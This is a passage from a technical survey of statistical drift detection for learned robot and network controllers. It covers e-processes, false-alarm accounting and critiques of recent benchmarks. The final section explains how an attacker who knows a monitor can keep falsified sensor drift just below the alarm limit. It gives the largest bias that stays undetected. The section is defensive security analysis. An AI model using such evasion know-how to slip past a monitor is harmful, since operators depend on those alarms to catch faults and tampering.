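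The joins between blocks break the correlation between samples, so the blocks must be long. With φ = 0.9, blocks of 100 samples understate the variance of a long average by about 9%. A limit meant to give one false alarm per million windows would then give about three. Blocks of 1,000 samples reduce that to 1.1.

Resampling cannot reproduce events that are missing from the baseline. A baseline of 10,000 samples contains few extreme residuals, so a limit set for one false alarm in a million still depends on an assumption about the tails of the residual distribution, however many artificial records an engineer builds from the baseline.

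### Limits for each operating mode

Suppose a robot arm's residual has a standard deviation of 1 unit when the arm is unloaded, which is 90% of the time, and 3 units when it is loaded. The standard deviation over all samples is 1.34 units, so a 4.89-sigma limit lies at 6.56 units. That is only 2.19 standard deviations for the loaded arm, and 2.9% of its samples cross it. The same limit is 6.56 standard deviations for the unloaded arm, which is needlessly high.

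The monitor can instead subtract the current mode's average residual from each residual and divide by that mode's standard deviation. All modes can then use the same limit, and a long window can continue across a change of mode. *A Review of Artificial Intelligence Impacting Statistical Process Monitoring and Future Directions* (2025) describes a similar method in factories that make small batches of different products. They transform the measurements so that several products can share a chart, and may use data from similar products to set limits for a new one. Borrowing data between a machine's modes is riskier because two modes that look alike may have different noise.

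### Heavy tails and short baselines

Many sensors produce extreme values more often than a normal distribution predicts. For example, samples from a moderately heavy-tailed distribution, Student's t with five degrees of freedom, fall more than 4.89 standard deviations from the mean about once in 680, compared with once in a million for a normal distribution. Averaging greatly reduces this effect. By a rough calculation, an average of 256 samples falls more than 4.89 of its own standard deviations from the mean about twice in a million. Heavy tails therefore mostly affect short windows, while correlation between samples mostly affects long ones.

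To restore a false-alarm rate of one in a million for single samples of this noise, the limit would have to be about 22 sigma, which is too high to be useful against a 6-sigma jump. Clipping each residual at 3 sigma works better. With the fifteen doubling windows and their limit of 5.40, no single outlier can raise an alarm, because even two clipped samples give a statistic of only 3·√2 = 4.24. But a 6-sigma jump then usually takes four samples to detect instead of one or two.

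A short baseline also adds error. The 2025 review gives 100 to 125 observations as a standard guideline for setting up a control chart. With 100 independent samples, the estimated standard deviation has a standard error of 7%. If the estimate is two standard errors too low, a limit set at 4.89 standard deviations is actually at 4.20 and gives 27 false alarms per million samples.

Errors in the estimated correlation matter more. When the correlation φ is 0.9, an estimate from 100 samples has a standard error of about 0.04. If the estimate is two standard errors too low, the average over a long window exceeds its limit about once in 2,100 samples instead of once in a million. The review also describes self-starting charts, which begin with little data and update their estimates as more arrives. If the machine is drifting, these updates absorb the drift, as a rolling baseline does.

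### Why repeated tests accumulate false alarms

An ordinary statistical test limits the chance of a false alarm for a single look at the data. At the usual 5% level, thirty independent daily tests have a 79% chance of raising at least one false alarm. Testing fourteen independent signals every day gives a 51% chance of at least one false alarm each day. If an operator keeps repeating a 5% test on a growing record, it is certain to raise a false alarm eventually.

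An e-process avoids this problem. It is a running measure of evidence, M, that starts at 1 and is never negative. If the machine is normal, the average of M is at most 1 whenever the operator decides to stop. M behaves like the money of a gambler who bets that the machine is not normal, at odds that give no advantage if it is.

The guarantee follows from this average. Suppose the monitor raises an alarm when M reaches 1/α, and let p be the probability that this ever happens on a normal machine. The average of M at stopping is then at least p/α. Since this average cannot exceed 1, p is at most α. For α = 5%, the alarm limit is 20.

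For independent normal residuals and a design jump of 1 sigma, multiplying M by e^(x − 0.5) at each sample gives an e-process. The five residuals from the earlier worked example (0.4, −0.6, 1.2, 0.8 and 1.6) take M to 0.90, 0.30, 0.61, 0.82 and 2.46, all far below 20. A CUSUM adds up the same exponents, x − 0.5, but resets its sum to zero whenever it would go negative.

Without that reset, M reacts slowly to a late change. If a jump of 1 sigma follows 1,000 normal samples, M takes about 1,000 more just to return to 1.

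Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022), in *E-detectors*, solve this by starting a new e-process at every sample and adding them up. On a normal machine, each new process adds at most 1 to the average total, so the average total at stopping is at most the average number of samples. Raising an alarm when the total reaches A therefore guarantees an average false-alarm interval of at least A samples. The method also works without a full model of the distribution for many kinds of data, including bounded data such as clipped residuals.

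An e-process's guarantee still depends on its assumptions. If the residual after a 2 sigma residual averages 1.8 sigma, a gambler who knows the last residual has an advantage even on a healthy machine, and the guarantee fails. The monitor must whiten correlated residuals first or use an e-process built for dependent data.

### Ever alarming and alarming seldom

A false-alarm interval of one million samples still allows about 32 false alarms a year at one sample a second. Moen's method instead limits the probability of ever raising a false alarm. With a 5% limit, at least 95% of normal machines would never have one.

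Saha and Ramdas (2026), in *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection*, build detectors of both types. The version with a false-alarm interval of A also limits the chance of a false alarm within the first m samples to m/A, or 8.6% in the first day for an interval of one million. To bound the chance of ever raising a false alarm, they multiply each new e-process by a weight, and the weights sum to at most 1. E-processes that start later get smaller weights, so detecting later changes takes more evidence.

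The extra delay grows with the logarithm of the time before the change. If the change comes after one million samples, the suggested weights with α = 5% require log evidence of about 23, compared with 13.8 for a false-alarm interval of one million samples. To first order, detection therefore takes about 65% longer for a jump and 18% longer for a ramp.

Their detectors have no frozen baseline and are not given the normal behaviour in advance. The behaviour after a change could have been normal for some other machine. If the probability of ever raising a false alarm is bounded, the detector therefore has some chance of never detecting the change, which makes the average delay infinite. The researchers give a delay that holds with high probability instead of an average. A detector with a frozen baseline can avoid this problem.

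Operators of machines that run for years will usually prefer to set alarm limits by the average time between false alarms, provided they can investigate an occasional one. Limiting the probability of ever raising a false alarm is better suited to a mission of limited length or an alarm that triggers a costly action.

### A monitor for learned safety certificates

*Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (Cao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) applies an e-process directly to a controller. A barrier certificate is a function B of the machine's state that is never negative, is at least 1 outside the safe region, and has an average next value no higher than its current value. If these conditions hold, the chance that the machine ever leaves the safe region is at most the value of B at the starting state. When a neural network learns B from data, the condition on the average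 may fail, either from the start or after the machine changes.

The monitor's null hypothesis is that this condition holds:

average of B(x(t+1)), given the past ≤ B(x(t))

At each step, the monitor multiplies its evidence M by 1 + λ·δ, where δ is the change in B and λ is the size of the bet. If B rises from 0.20 to 0.22 and λ is 4, M grows by 8%. The monitor sets λ using only past changes in B, giving recent ones more weight, and sets it to zero when B has been falling. λ never exceeds 1/B, so M cannot become negative.

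The chance of a false alarm during one run is at most α, however often the operator checks. The proof assumes that the monitor can measure the state needed to compute B, and that B and the policy stay fixed during the run. It doesn't require a model of the machine, calibration data or independence between successive states.

The researchers simulated two systems with valid certificates, using 1,000 starting states, 1,000 runs from each and α = 5%. The highest false-alarm rate for any starting state was 0.9% in one system and zero in the other. They also tested two invalid certificates, one of which became invalid when a disturbance began at step 100. The alarm rate exceeded 5% for 82% and 79% of starting states. With a simpler monitor that compares B with its initial value, the shares were 18% and 24%.

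Many individual runs still ended without an alarm. With a stricter limit early in the run, the monitor raised alarms in about 47% of the 400-step runs under each invalid certificate. The runs with the added disturbance never left the safe region, so alarms in those runs showed that the certificate was wrong but did not indicate danger.

Researchers injected six faults, such as rotated motion commands or a constant push, into a simulated robot arm controlled by a learned policy. The arm left its safe workspace in 83 of 180 faulty runs without the monitor, and in 19 when alarms were used to stop the arm. None of the 30 fault-free runs raised an alarm. In some runs, the arm left within 35 to 39 steps, before enough evidence had accumulated for an alarm.

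That result used a limit that starts low and rises during the run, which weakens the guarantee from 10% to about 27%. With a constant limit and the full 10% guarantee, the arm left its workspace in 40 runs.

The robot faults were present throughout each run, so these tests provide little evidence about slow drift. The monitor also discards its evidence at the start of each run. It would miss a violation so small that detecting it takes fifty runs of data, while false alarms could still add up over those runs. Dividing α among the runs would limit the overall chance of a false alarm, but with a combined limit of 5% over 1,000 runs, M would have to reach 20,000 instead of 20 to raise an alarm in any one run.

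### Counting true, false and repeated alarms

A drifting machine can trigger an alarm at every sample, and a test result depends heavily on how the tester counts those alarms. In *Yet Another Concept Drift Benchmark?*, Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle (2026) define a detection window that starts at the onset of each change and lasts for a set maximum delay. They count the first alarm in a window as a true detection, later alarms in that window as repeated alarms, and alarms outside every window as false.

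They then calculate three numbers:

- The true detection rate is the share of changes detected.
- The false alarm rate is the number of false alarms divided by true and false alarms together, leaving out repeated ones.
- The normalized delay is the average delay divided by the maximum delay.

Suppose a record contains four changes and a monitor raises 20 alarms, of which 3 are true, 12 repeated and 5 false. The true detection rate is 3/4, or 75%. The false alarm rate, excluding repeated alarms, is 5/8, or about 63%. Counting repeated alarms as false would raise the false alarm rate to 17/20, or 85%.

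This false alarm rate is the share of alarms that are false, so it depends on how many changes the test contains. If the record were ten times as long with the same four changes, the rate would rise to about 94%, even though the monitor was no worse. The false-alarm interval would stay at 200,000 samples, so it is the better measure for a machine that operates normally for months.

When a controller drifts slowly, it is better to base the maximum delay on the time to hazard (the time until nobody can keep the machine safe). In their tests, Iovine and colleagues set the maximum delay to the number of recent samples that their reference classifier uses. If that number is 1,000, an alarm 10,000 samples into a very slow drift counts as both a miss and a false alarm, even if years remain before any damage.

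The false alarm rate also depends on the learner being monitored. Iovine and colleagues ran the same detectors on the same gradual drift with three different classifiers. DDM, a detector that signals drift when the error rate rises, averaged 238,456 samples between false alarms with the first classifier and 1,408 with the second. In their main comparison of ten detectors on 16 datasets, detectors generally did worse on gradual drift than on abrupt changes, and none was best on every measure. ADWIN ranked highest for detection but was prone to false alarms, while DDM and Page–Hinkley, a relative of the CUSUM, raised fewer false alarms but reacted more slowly. All ten used their default settings, which may have put some at a disadvantage.

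### Detectors under continuous monitoring

In *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, Singh (2026) simulated 30 days of drift-free monitoring on census records with 14 features. Each day, five detectors compared a new batch of 50 to 500 records with a fixed reference. Singh repeated each test with five random seeds.

Singh kept the alarm limit for the population stability index (PSI), a common industry measure that compares histograms, at 0.2 for every batch size. With batches of 50 records, the index raised false alarms on all 30 days. The average number of days with false alarms fell to 29 with batches of 100, 12.2 with 150, 1.6 with 200 and zero with 300 or more. Random variation explains the pattern. When nothing has changed, an index with ten bins averages roughly 9/n for n records, which is 0.18 for 50 records and 0.045 for 200.

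Singh also shifted the age feature gradually over ten days. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares the distribution of one feature at a time, raised alarms on 30% of drift days for a 5-year shift and on 90% for a 20-year shift. Maximum mean discrepancy, which compares all features together, had few false alarms but detected none of the shifts at its default settings.

Singh concludes that correcting for multiple tests substantially reduced false alarms, but in the detailed results the counts with and without the correction are identical at every batch size. Singh also gives the wrong corrected level, 0.007 instead of 0.05/14 = 0.0036. The finding about PSI does not depend on this correction.

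In *What Changed?*, Oda (2026) compares detectors more fairly by matching their false alarms. Oda ran each detector on four types of 20,000-sample stream, with ten random seeds per type. Three types had an abrupt change at the midpoint and the fourth had none. Oda first used the default settings, then searched for a setting that gave no false alarms on separate, unchanged streams.

| Detector | False alarms at default settings | After matching to zero false alarms |
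|---|---|---|
| ADWIN | 18% | Missed 60% of changes in one stream type |
| Page–Hinkley | 13% | Missed all changes in that stream type |
| DDM | 65% | No suitable setting found |
| EDDM, a variant of DDM | 100% | No suitable setting found |
| Oda's own monitor | 0% | Already at zero, with no misses |

Oda's monitor took 500 to 1,650 samples to detect changes, while DDM at its default settings took 21 to 660. WATCH, another recent method, also reacted to strong changes much faster than Oda's monitor. But Oda's reimplementation of WATCH raised false alarms on two of five new streams that contained no change, at every limit tried, so a setting that had worked on the calibration streams failed on others.

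Oda designed both the winning monitor and the benchmark, and the synthetic changes were all abrupt. Both studies also use data for classifiers, and several of the detectors need a correct answer for each sample (a later section covers monitoring with few correct answers). For controllers, the method of comparison is more useful than the ranking. It involves matching the false-alarm rates on one set of normal records, checking them on another, and only then comparing the delays.

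### How long to test

Oda's monitor raised no false alarms in 40 runs, but Oda notes that this only shows, at 95% confidence, that the chance of a false alarm per run is below about 9%. In general, if no events occur in n independent trials, the rate is below about 3/n at the same confidence, because a true rate of 3/n would leave only a 5% chance of seeing no events.

To support a claim of one false alarm per million samples, a test needs about three million alarm-free samples, or 35 days at one sample a second. If one false alarm occurs, the test needs about 4.7 million samples (55 days), and if two occur, it needs about 6.3 million (73 days). A cluster of alarms from overlapping windows counts as one event.

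Faster sampling shortens the test but does not make the claim more useful. At 100 samples a second, three million samples take only 8.3 hours, but one false alarm per million samples then means one every 2.8 hours. A rate per unit of time is clearer. A claim of at most one false alarm a year needs three years of operation without a false alarm, which thirty-six identical machines could provide in a month. That result would not cover the rest of the year, though, because all the machines would have run in the same season.

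## What tests on learned controllers have found

Tests of drift monitors on learned controllers rarely set the monitors to the same false-alarm rate before comparing their detection delays, and most inject sudden changes. Hong's preprint *The Boiling Frog Threshold* (2026) reports the most detailed test of gradual drift and makes the broadest claims about what a monitor cannot detect.

### Gradual drift in four simulated robots

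Hong trained walking policies by trial and error for four robots in MuJoCo, a physics simulator: HalfCheetah (a two-legged runner that moves in a plane), Walker2d (a pair of legs), Ant (four legs) and Hopper (a single leg). For each robot, Hong then trained a neural network to predict the next observation from the current observation and command, and monitored the squared error of this prediction.

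Each run lasted up to 1,000 steps, and the first 300, which were normal, served as the baseline. Hong then added an offset to the robot's velocity readings that grew by ε at every step, much as a sensor drifts. The 16 values of ε ranged from 0.0001 to 0.5, so the offset at the end of a 1,000-step run ranged from 0.07 to 350. Each condition had 80 runs.

Three families of detector watched the error:

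- The Doubt Index is an EWMA of the error. It raises an alarm after W steps in a row at more than z baseline standard deviations above the baseline average.
- The variance detector compares the variance of the error over 50 steps with its baseline value, and needs five such windows in a row.
- The percentile detector compares the errors in a five-step window with the 95th or 99th percentile of the baseline errors.

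With every detector, the share of runs that ended in an alarm rose from almost none to almost all over a narrow range of ε. Hong calls the position of this rise the detection threshold, ε*, and fits it for the Doubt Index with a power law:

ε* = c · z^a · W^b

| Robot | Baseline squared error | Threshold ε* | a | b | Variation explained (R²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 0.163 | 0.0003–0.004 | 0.43 | 0.23 | 0.97 |
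| Walker2d | 0.095 | 0.0003–0.003 | 0.61 | 1.00 | 0.78 |
| Ant | 0.025 | 0.0001–0.001 | 1.35 | 0.46 | 0.89 |
| Hopper | 0.002 | 0.007–0.012 | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.95 |

Doubling z raises the threshold by about 35% for HalfCheetah and 155% for Ant, which Hong attributes to heavier tails in Ant's errors. A single formula for all four robots explains only 45% of the variation, so a threshold measured on one robot is a poor predictor of the threshold for another.

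The law fits well within each robot, but each fit uses few points. Hong tested nine Doubt Index settings and left out those with W = 1, so at most eight points determine three parameters. For HalfCheetah, the fitted law predicts only about a twofold difference between the loosest and strictest remaining settings. Most of that robot's thirteenfold range must therefore come from the omitted settings.

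Hong concludes that the model absorbs drift below ε* as normal variation, but the length of the runs more simply explains at least part of the threshold. Because the baseline is frozen, the detectors respond to the size of the offset, which is ε times the number of steps. A detector that needs an offset of 0.7 catches a drift of 0.001 per step within 700 steps. It would need 7,000 steps to catch a drift of 0.0001 per step, so that drift would be missed in a 1,000-step run. The delay formulas also give no rate below which drift is never detected.

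Hong widened the prediction network from 128 to 1,024 units, which cut HalfCheetah's baseline error by 43% but left the thresholds essentially unchanged. Hopper had the most accurate model but the highest threshold. Hong attributes this to differences in how strongly each robot's error responds to drift. Hopper's early falls may also contribute, since they leave the offset less time to grow.

### False alarms without a fault

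On Walker2d, the detectors raised alarms in 12 to 44% of runs with almost no drift. Assuming a constant rate over 700 steps, that is one false alarm every 1,200 to 5,500 steps. At a drift of 0.003 per step, settings that detected drift more often also raised proportionally more false alarms, so no setting reliably distinguished these runs from those with almost no drift.

Hong corrects for false alarms by subtracting the false-alarm rate from the detection rate and dividing the result by one minus the false-alarm rate. With 44% false alarms, a raw detection rate of 50% becomes 11%. After the correction, all Doubt Index settings gave a threshold of about 0.002 on Walker2d.

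The false-alarm rate comes from runs that had slight drift, with ε = 0.0001 rather than zero. The offset in those runs reaches 0.07, and 0.0001 is also the lowest threshold for Ant. Some of the "false" alarms may therefore be real detections. Runs with no drift could have shown whether they were.

Another likely cause is that prediction errors change during a normal run. *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) tested fifteen detectors on six simulated tasks, with ten trained policies per task. On fault-free runs, eight of the fifteen distinguished the later part of the run from the earlier part, as if a fault had occurred in between. In an earlier test on a simulated lunar lander, one detector had an area under the curve of 0.90 when the comparison was with earlier steps of the same run,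 but 0.54, barely better than chance, when it was with the same steps of a fault-free run. Hong's baseline has this weakness because it comes from the first 300 steps of each run.

This also weakens Hong's argument against the CUSUM, which raised false alarms in more than 95% of runs without drift. Hong calls such methods fundamentally unsuited to prediction errors because the errors are not stationary, but a designer can subtract the normal average for each time step and divide by the normal standard deviation, as Mittag and colleagues do, and then set the alarm limit using resampled data.

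Greenberg and Mannor (2020) applied a similar approach to the rewards that trained policies earn in *Detecting Rewards Deterioration in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*. In HalfCheetah, these rewards stayed correlated for hundreds of steps, and the correlation varied with the point in the run. They weighted each time step by the inverse of the measured covariance and set the alarm limit by resampling whole runs, which kept false alarms under control. The test detected deterioration sooner and more often than three alternatives, in some cases by orders of magnitude.

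### Hopper falls before the alarm

At ε = 0.05, Hopper fell an average of 25 steps after the drift began, and no detector raised an alarm. Hong estimates that the detectors needed about 50 steps of drifting data. At nearly every drift intensity, more than 99% of Hopper's runs ended in a fall.

About half of its runs ended in a fall even near zero drift, so a fall before an alarm does not prove that the drift caused it. At ε = 0.05 the drift almost certainly was the cause, because if half the runs fell at a constant rate over 700 steps, only about 2% would fall within the first 25. At the lowest intensities, telling whether drift caused the falls would require comparing survival times with those of drift-free runs.

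Hong concludes that no internal monitor can catch this failure and recommends an external one. The experiments support that conclusion only for monitors of squared one-step error, because every detector used that signal. Hong did not test body tilt or joint torque, which might give an earlier warning. The result does show why detection delay should be compared with the time to hazard, since a delay of 50 steps would be quick for Ant but is too slow for Hopper.

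### Is periodic drift undetectable?

Hong also replaced the growing offset with one that oscillates as ε·sin(2πt/100), repeating every 100 steps. No detector family caught it on any robot at any intensity. Hong concludes that periodic drift is a fundamental blind spot of world models, because positive and negative deviations cancel.

The two kinds of drift in the comparison differ in size as well as shape. At the same ε, the linear offset grows to 700ε, while the periodic one never exceeds ε. The average squared offset is about 327,000 times as large for the linear drift. In Hong's spectral comparison on HalfCheetah, with ε = 0.01, the linear offset reaches 7 and the periodic one 0.01. The robot's typical prediction error is about 0.4 (the square root of 0.163), so an offset of 0.01 would be hard to detect whatever its shape.

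Even the strongest periodic drift, with ε = 0.5, has the same average squared offset as a linear drift of about 0.0009 per step. This rate is far below Hopper's thresholds and within the threshold range of the other three robots, so the stricter detectors would probably have missed it anyway.

One-step prediction may explain why even the most sensitive settings missed the strongest oscillation, as with the biased thermometer. If the network passes the offset on to its prediction, the error contains mainly the change in the offset between two steps, which is at most 6.3% of the amplitude. The oscillation's size is not a full explanation, since these settings had thresholds well below 0.0009 and should have caught it. Cancellation is also unconvincing, because the monitored error is squared and deviations in both directions increase it.

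The periodic results are also hard to reconcile with those for Walker2d. At ε = 0.0001, the oscillation is negligible, so the detectors should have raised about as many false alarms as they did in the almost drift-free runs. Yet Hong reports alarm rates indistinguishable from zero under periodic drift, compared with 12 to 44% in those runs. Either many of the earlier alarms were real detections, or the two experiments used different settings or corrections.

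In principle, a monitor can detect any oscillation that leaves a trace in the residual. Suppose the signed residual, before squaring, contains a sine wave with an amplitude of A sigma. Averages over many cycles cancel the wave, but a test matched to its period and phase gains an average of A²/4 of evidence per sample. With the running example's budget of one false alarm per million samples, this test needs about 4·13.8/A² samples, or 221 for an amplitude of 0.5 sigma. Searching over unknown periods and phases takes more samples. Ordinary averages are less sensitive than the matched test. Of the fifteen doubling windows, the 32-sample one responds most strongly to a 100-sample period, but the wave needs an amplitude of about 1.1 sigma for that window to detect it.

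Other work treats repeating or correlated disturbances as a separate detection problem. *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes DEXTER, a detector for noise that is correlated over time, and a version that adds a CUSUM. It suggests pairing such a detector with one that looks for single-step disturbances. In *Drift-to-Action Controllers* (2026), a monitor on an image classifier took 14 to 15 time units to detect a recurring shift, 15 for a sudden shift and 16 to 19 for a gradual one. This result shows that repetition alone doesn't hide a change, though a recurring image shift differs from a small sine wave in a sensor signal.

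A fair test would match the linear and oscillating drifts by size. A linear offset that climbs to 0.7 has the same average squared size as an oscillation with an amplitude of 0.57. The test should also match the drifts by how much they harm the robot's performance, since equal offsets can have unequal effects. It would need oscillation periods from tens to thousands of steps, a ramp that stops growing at the same peak, and runs without drift so that the detectors can be set to equal false-alarm rates. The detectors should include one that tracks each sensor's signed error and one that looks for oscillations.

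### A drift detector for mobile networks

Some mobile networks let outside companies supply control programs, such as one that switches off idle cells to save energy. *OpenTwin* (Zhang, Hossen and colleagues, 2026) tests each proposed action on a digital twin, a simulator kept in step with the live network. Its drift detector tracks the weighted percentage difference between the twin's output and the network's measurements. A rise in this difference means the twin no longer matches the network, but does not show whether the control program has become worse.

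The detector is an e-process that considers several shift sizes at once:

E(t) = the sum over k of π(k) · exp[δ(k)·x(1) − δ(k)²/2] · … · exp[δ(k)·x(t) − δ(k)²/2]

Here x is the standardized difference, each δ(k) is a possible shift in units of sigma, and the weights π(k) add up to 1. Because the weights cover several possible shifts, the designer doesn't need to know the size of the shift in advance. The alarm limit in the delay tests is 1,000.

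On simulated streams, the average detection delay fell from 68.9 samples for a shift of 0.5 sigma to 2.5 for a shift of 3 sigma. The first-order formula with ln(1,000) gives 55 and 1.5, so covering several shift sizes adds little delay. The detector raised no false alarms in two million simulated normal samples. In a separate test over 5,000 drift-free samples, with a check at every sample and a 5% limit on the chance of any false alarm, it raised a false alarm in 2.3% of streams, compared with 51% for an ordinary z-test.

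The proof of the short delay assumes that the change starts just after a reset. If drift starts later, the monitor first has to regain the evidence it lost during normal operation, as with the simple e-process described earlier. The figure of 68.9 samples therefore underestimates the delay for slow drift that begins months after the last reset.

Zhang and colleagues also tested the system on real network software with a simulated radio link. They made twenty ten-minute recordings with one measurement report a second, and changed the traffic partway through eight of them. The detector caught five of these changes and an unplanned traffic failure, each one report after onset. It raised no alarm for the other three changes. One came while the twin was already being refitted, and the twin's continuous calibration adjusted to the other two. An adaptive controller can hide a fault in much the same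 way. On radio hardware, the detector caught each shock in a two-round sequence after two reports. These tests used abrupt changes, and Zhang and colleagues give no false-alarm rate for them.

### Agents that are still learning

A controller's performance changes as it keeps training, and a monitor has to distinguish this from the effect of a change in the task. Saberi Khomami and Vassileva (2026), in *Online Change-point Detection for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, studied two simulated agents that learn to cooperate. One agent, the speaker, sees the target's colour and sends a message that the other, the listener, uses to find the target. Training lasted 40,000 episodes of 25 steps each. Halfway through, the researchers changed either the colours or the reward rule, with three runs for each change.

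The detector averages the total reward over 8 episodes, computes how much this average has recently fluctuated, and compares the newest 10 values with earlier ones in a 25-episode window. It was also tested without the fluctuation step and on the raw rewards.

| Detector | Change | Delay, in episodes | Alarms before the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full detector | Reward rule | 251 | 10.7 |
| Full detector | Colours | 262 | 8.3 |
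| Average only | Reward rule | 104 | 298 |
| Average only | Colours | 52 | 300 |
| Raw rewards | Reward rule | 18,424 (1 of 3 runs) | 0 |
| Raw rewards | Colours | 4,178 (1 of 3 runs) | 0.3 |

The fastest detector's alarms after the change may have been false. It raised about 300 alarms in the 20,000 episodes before the change, or one every 67 episodes. At that rate, a false alarm would be expected within about 67 episodes of any point, so the measured delays of 52 and 104 episodes are no better than chance. The detector probably raised too many alarms because the statistical test assumes independent values, while neighbouring 8-episode averages are correlated because they share seven of their eight episodes.

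Before the change, the full detector raised an alarm only once every 1,900 to 2,400 episodes, so its delays of about 250 episodes suggest that it was responding to the change rather than raising alarms by chance. However, there were only six runs, and the delay after the reward change varied widely between them, with a standard deviation of 196 episodes.

The window length had a large and irregular effect on the detection delay. With the colour change, the delay was 674 episodes for a 5-episode average, 262 for 8 and 1,100 for 10. The researchers chose 8 after seeing results from the same three runs they report, so the published delay is probably shorter than new runs would show. The detector's design also suits sudden changes, because it responds to the squared change between successive averages, which stays small during a steady slow decline however far performance falls.

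### Failure monitors that learn from outcomes

Vision-language-action models turn camera images and a written instruction into robot commands. *Streaming Failure Forecasting* (Jadhav, Beriwala and colleagues, 2026) monitors such models with a small network that uses their internal activations to score the risk that the current episode will fail. After each episode, the monitor refits only its last layer, based on whether the robot succeeded.

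The alarm limit changes only after successful episodes, because an alarm can be false only in those episodes. A successful episode with an alarm raises the limit by 0.045, and one without an alarm lowers it by 0.005. These changes balance when 10% of successful episodes cause an alarm.

Jadhav and colleagues simulated household tasks with dimmer light, recoloured objects, a moved camera or worn hardware. After 200 normal episodes, conditions changed abruptly every 60 episodes. They measured how often a monitor gave a failing episode a higher peak score than a successful episode of the same task. On this measure, the learning monitor beat an otherwise identical frozen monitor by 0.02 to 0.05 on four of five test suites, with no clear difference on the fifth.

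In simulation, every failed episode runs until the time limit, so on one suite a detector that tracked only elapsed time would flag all failures with only 10% false alarms. To keep the comparison fair, the researchers compare scores only up to the time of the shortest success, where elapsed time predicts failure no better than chance.

Across the suites, the monitor raised false alarms in 8.2 to 8.9% of successful episodes, close to the 10% target. When dim light and recoloured objects were combined, the rate rose to between 19 and 37%, worse than the frozen monitor's 14 to 28%. The guarantee covers the average over the whole stream, not each condition. Failures also became much more common, leaving few successes for adjusting the alarm limit. On one suite, 77% of episodes failed under this compound drift, so a block of 60 episodes contained only about 14 successes.

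The test measures how early the monitor predicts a failure, not how quickly it detects a change in conditions. On the main suite, the monitor flagged 48% of failing episodes before the time at which the shortest successful episode ended, compared with 39% for the frozen monitor. A third monitor, which reset itself after a statistical drift test, reacted a median of 17 episodes late on the suite used for development and ranked failures worse than the frozen monitor on all six suites.

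Jadhav and colleagues also replayed 434 recorded runs of four models on real robot arms, with a switch of task or policy version partway through. After the switch, the learning monitor ranked a failure above a success 66% of the time, compared with 54% for the frozen one. The two were level for the first ten runs after the switch, but the learning monitor was well ahead by runs 21 to 30. Before the switch, the learning monitor was worse than the frozen one, at 56% against 62%. They had only five runs for calibration, too few to measure a meaningful false-alarm rate on the real data.

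### The results side by side

The studies measure delay and false alarms in different units, so the table cannot rank their detectors.

| Study | Change injected | Windows or memory | Delay | False alarms | Setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hong | Growing or oscillating offset in velocity readings | EWMA with 1–20 steps in a row; 50-step variance; 5-step percentile | About 50 steps of data needed in Hopper; otherwise only detection rates | 12–44% of Walker2d runs | Simulated |
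| Zhang and colleagues, artificial streams | Jumps of 0.5 to 3 sigma | All samples since the last reset | 68.9 to 2.5 samples | None in two million samples | Simulated |
| Zhang and colleagues, testbeds | Abrupt changes in traffic or radio signal | Same | 1–2 reports; no alarm for 3 of 8 planned traffic changes | Not reported | Real network software; partly real radio |
| Saberi Khomami and Vassileva | New reward rule or colours | 8-episode average; 25-episode comparison | 251 and 262 episodes | 10.7 and 8.3 in 20,000 episodes | Simulated |
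| Jadhav and colleagues, simulation | Light, objects, camera or wear, in blocks | All past episodes, with slowly fading weight | 48% of failures flagged before the shortest success | 8.2–8.9% of successes; 19–37% under compound drift | Simulated |
| Jadhav and colleagues, robot arms | New task or policy version | Same | Ahead of the frozen monitor by runs 21–30 | Not measured | Replayed physical runs |

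### One window or several

None of these studies, and apparently no other published study, compares one window with several on the same learned controller. The case for combining windows on learned controllers therefore rests on the mathematics and indirect evidence.

Mittag and colleagues tested averaging windows of 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 steps on the same trained policies. At a middle level of severity, moving from 1 step to 20 raised the area under the curve by 0.040, four times as much as giving the detector the policy's commands did. Longer windows also delayed the alarm. Using several windows together is meant to ease this trade-off, but the study tested only one length at a time.

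Greenberg and Mannor come closer to a multi-window monitor, since their online test uses several lookback horizons at once. But the improvements they report are over other test statistics, so we can't tell from them how much the extra horizons contributed. The mixture in *OpenTwin* similarly covers both small and large shifts, but Zhang and colleagues did not compare it with a version designed for a single shift.

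The closest direct comparison uses simulated bandits, learners that repeatedly choose between options with unknown payoffs. *Adapting to Decision-Relevant Non-Stationarity in Decentralized Heterogeneous Bandits* (2026) tested monitors that had to ignore periodic drift in the payoffs but react when a different option became the best. A monitor with a short window was fast but reacted wrongly in 1 of 30 runs. One with a long window never reacted wrongly but was slow, and one with a set of windows of doubling length was fast and never reacted wrongly. This is weak evidence of a difference in safety, because a monitor with the short window's error rate would still have a 36% chance of making no errors in 30 runs. Bandits also have no sensors, motors or feedback loop that could hide a fault.

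The missing experiment could use Hong's robots, preferably HalfCheetah and Ant because they stay upright. The runs would have to be much longer than 1,000 steps to include slow drift, and the baseline should come from the same time steps of separate normal runs. Each monitor would run on the same residual at the same measured false-alarm rate, once with each single window and once with all of them. For independent noise, the earlier formulas predict that fifteen windows detect slow drift much sooner than a single-sample limit does, and large jumps almost as soon. This prediction is still untested on walking robots, whose errors are correlated and whose policies react to the drift.

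## Drift that is deliberately kept below the alarm limit

In Hong's tests, the sensor offset grew at a fixed rate regardless of what the detector did. An attacker who falsifies a sensor and knows how the monitor works can instead keep the offset just below the alarm limit. Detection delay is then a poor measure, because the alarm may never come. A designer can still calculate how much harm the drift can do while it stays undetected.

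### Measuring harm instead of delay

*Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems* (Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues, 2016) proposes such a measure. Urbina and colleagues assume an attacker who knows the model, the statistic and the alarm limit, and who adapts when the limit changes. No detector catches such an attacker, so detection rates cannot be used to compare detectors. They instead plot the time between false alarms against the largest deviation per unit of time that an undetected attacker can force on an important variable, such as the level in a tank. Of two detectors with the same time between false alarms, the better one allows the smaller deviation.

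In the running example, suppose the residual comes from a flow meter with a sigma of 1 litre a minute. A controller uses the meter to keep a tank's inflow equal to its outflow. If the meter reads slightly low, the controller lets in slightly too much water, and the excess builds up in the tank. If we ignore noise, a lasting bias stays undetected as long as it is below the alarm limit divided by the square root of the window length.

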